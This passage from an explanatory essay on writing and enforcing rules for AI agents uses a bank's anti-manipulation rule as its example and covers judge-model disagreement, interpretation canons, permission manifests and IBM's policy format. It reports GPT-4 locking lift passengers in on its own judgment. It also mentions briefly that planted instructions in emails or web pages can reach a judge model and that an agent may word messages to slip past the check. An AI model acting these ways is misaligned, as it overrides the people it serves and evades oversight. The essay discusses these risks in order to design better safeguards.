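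Judgement can also go badly wrong. In an experiment by He and colleagues, GPT-4 controlled a fictional lift under Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. A passenger told the model that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple asked for the lobby, it shut the doors and locked them in for their own safety. Later, under the same law, it let them out on the grounds that further confinement might do more harm than good.

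Their main experiment measured how often models disagree about such rules. They rewrote 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution as requirements on a single answer, such as "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then judged whether answers in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. This happened in more than 85% of conversations for two rules, one of which requires an answer to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

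With this much disagreement, the choice of judge would often decide whether the bank's message goes out. That doesn't mean models read a third of the rules in wholly different ways, because unanimity among five judges is a demanding test. If each judge independently departed from the obvious answer 13% of the time, the five would fail to agree in half the conversations.

Courts face the same difficulty and have canons of interpretation, which are conventions about how to read a text. He and colleagues turned 12 of these into instructions. One tells the model to read the rule narrowly and stick to its wording, another to read it broadly in the light of its purpose. They tried each instruction on the five most disputed rules and 5,000 conversations, and measured disagreement by entropy. For yes-or-no verdicts, entropy is

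H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of judges who answer yes. It is 0 if all judges agree, 0.72 if five judges split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two.

The models disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no instruction on how to read the rule. Many of the 12 instructions improved agreement on a rule against unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit. Without instructions, all five models leaned towards broad readings on average, though not for every rule. Nobody has tested R6 in this way, but if a bank gives its judge no guidance, the judge might block more than the compliance team intended.

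He et al. also tried changing the rules. One model proposed ten new wordings in each round, and another judged test cases under each wording 12 times, once for each canon. The wording with the least disagreement went into the next round. A variant used reinforcement learning and penalized long edits. The table gives the average entropy on 5,000 fresh conversations and abridges the longer rules.

| Original | Entropy | Revision | Entropy |
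|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | 0.345 | not infringe upon them | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | 0.317 | not contain anything that violates it | 0.051 |
| minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.033 |
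| minimize long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | prioritize actions that reduce such risks | 0.016 |

The drop is large, but the top three revisions turn a duty into a ban. A cake recipe doesn't oppose torture, so a literal reader could fail it under the original rule, but it would pass the revised rule because it doesn't promote torture. The models may have agreed more because the new rules are irrelevant to most conversations. (The paper's discussion describes the torture revision in the opposite direction, but its lists of rules give the order shown here.) Most of the seven people who compared these versions saw no substantial change in meaning.

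A search for agreement can also find the wrong rule. "No message may contain the letter z" would bring entropy close to zero. The penalty on edits offers limited protection because it counts characters, and inserting "not" reverses a rule by adding only four characters. He and colleagues say that their method doesn't guarantee what the rule's author intended. Someone at the bank would have to check which messages each proposed wording of R6 now lets through.

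Edelman and colleagues object to unstructured text as a format, however carefully people word it. Suppose a student asks a model that must "be helpful" for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers helps the student pass, refusing helps the student learn, and explaining the concepts does some of each. The instruction doesn't specify how helpfulness relates to learning or honesty, so the model has to work it out each time. If something goes wrong, developers can't tell which word the model misread. Testing two principles together doesn't show how the model will behave when developers add a third. Hastily adding "but be safe" might make the model refuse to give any medical advice. And no one can prove that the model will never give a certain kind of harmful advice, because a proof would need structure that the text lacks.

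They are right about proof, but typed structure doesn't remove the problem by itself. The Cedar rule had plenty of structure, yet its `manipulates` field could still mean anything. Their complaint about inconsistency is empirical, and the experiments with canons suggest that simpler remedies can reduce the inconsistency. Prose cannot give a bank a guarantee about every message, but a bank that would be satisfied with a human compliance officer has already accepted something less than a proof.

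Courts offer further safeguards to borrow. He and colleagues point out that judges follow precedent, that legislatures leave records of what they meant, and that courts can strike down a law that is too vague. Training on written principles has no comparable safeguards. For R6, the bank could run a sample of messages through several models and pick out those that get different verdicts. A compliance officer decides these cases and writes down the reasons. The bank adds the rulings to the judge model's instructions and reruns the old cases to see whether any verdict has changed. A sensible early entry would be "True warnings about fraud are not manipulation, even if they frighten the customer."

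This procedure detects mistakes only when the models disagree, so it misses the ones they share. If all the models label the message about the premium account harmless, nobody will send it to the compliance officer. The judge also reads text that an attacker may have influenced, so instructions hidden in a merchant's email could reach it through the agent's draft.

### Typed rules beside prose

Two recent formats put exact rules and prose in the same file. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, propose one for websites that want to tell visiting AI agents what they may do. Its resource rules concern parts of the page. This one lets an agent click the "Post" button ten times an hour:

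```
{
  "verb": "click_element",
  "selector": "#post",
  "allowed": true,
  "modifiers": {
    "rate_limit": { "max_requests": 10, "window_seconds": 3600 }
  }
}
```

The software that controls the agent's browser checks the rule before each click and blocks the eleventh. Other behaviour doesn't correspond to a button, and for this the file has action guidelines:

```
{
  "directive": "MUST NOT",
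  "description": "Send direct messages to users.",
  "exceptions": "MAY message site administrators."
}
```

Only the directive has fixed values (MUST, MUST NOT, SHOULD and SHOULD NOT). The rest is prose, which goes into the agent's prompt. Marro and colleagues admit that this cannot guarantee compliance, and that a malicious site could use the descriptions to plant instructions. Following the directive is voluntary too, because an agent whose developers ignore the file can still click anything. The format suits agents that are built to cooperate and need instructions for doing so. A bank controls its own gateway, so it can enforce the directive whether or not anyone else cooperates.

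IBM's format covers what a model may say. Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026), in *Granite. Trust Policy Tools*, argue that languages such as Cedar and XACML answer whether a user may access a resource, and leave open what a reply may contain and how the model should decline. R6 might look like this, with some fields omitted:

```
risk: manipulation_of_customers
description: Messages that might manipulate a customer
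short_reply_type: ESCALATE_TO_HUMAN
exception: MANIPULATION_EXCEPTION
policy:
  reply_cannot_contain:
    - False deadlines or threats
    - Offers of a paid product that hide a suitable free one
  reply_may_contain:
    - True warnings about fraud
    - Prices that the customer asked for
```

The reply type comes from a list that also includes an explicit refusal, a partial answer, and a normal answer that the system logs for review. The exception is a code that other software can act on, such as by opening a case with the compliance team. The format therefore specifies exactly what happens after a violation, but a model is used to determine from the prose whether a violation occurred. IBM's tools can pass the prose to Granite Guardian, a model that checks text against user-supplied criteria.

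Baracaldo and colleagues say that free-form policies are ambiguous, so nobody can reliably enforce them. Yet each entry in their two lists is free text. They consider the entries precise enough for a model to enforce, but they do not report how consistently models apply them. People would argue over "suitable" in the example above just as they would over "manipulate", only about fewer messages. Their tool for finding conflicts between policies compares topics and wording, and they advise experts to verify its output. Cedar's analysis can prove that two rules never conflict, but it cannot interpret the meaning of a sentence.

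Five colleagues with legal, security and AI backgrounds also tried the format by revising 102 draft policies, and a sixth with real authority in the company approved or rejected the results. The set shrank to 80, largely because the group merged duplicates. In a second trial, three legal experts wrote a new policy from scratch and found the format easy to understand. Both groups largely ignored the typed fields, and the legal experts copied the file into Word to edit it. Nine people from one company are too few to support firm conclusions, but the trials suggest that compliance officers could write the lists and developers could add the reply types and codes afterwards.

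### Choosing for R6

The bank could start by sorting its messages by how much harm a mistake would do. A clumsy reminder does little harm, so it is enough to audit reminders after they are sent. A loan that a customer takes out under pressure may be hard to undo, so the bank has to check loan offers before sending them. The bank could let the agent send reminders from approved templates, require prices and alternatives in product offers, and hold loan offers until a person has read them.

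Volume limits how many cases people can review. Three hundred loan offers a month would take a reviewer ten hours at two minutes each. For 100,000 free-text replies, the bank needs a classifier or a model to choose which ones a person reads, plus a random sample of the rest to estimate what it misses. If the same question keeps coming back to reviewers, that is a reason to turn their answer into a rule, because the work of drafting it will then be spread over many cases.

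The bank should also ask who gains when a bad message gets through. A fraudster who has planted instructions in an email can word them to influence a model that judges the reply. Even without a fraudster, an agent whose training rewards sales may drift towards whatever wording the check allows. Exact rules resist both problems best, because no phrasing can make Cedar ignore a missing price, although the agent can still be manipulative in ways the rule doesn't mention. Classifiers and model judges need limits on retries and regular tests with messages written to fool them.

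Finally, a customer or a regulator may want to know why the agent sent a message or refused to. With a stipulated rule, the bank can point to the missing price. A reviewer can explain a decision, and another reviewer can dispute it. A model can also write an explanation, but it may not reflect what led to the verdict. If the bank has only a classifier score of 0.83, it can show that the engine applied the threshold correctly, but it can't tell the customer why the message received that score.
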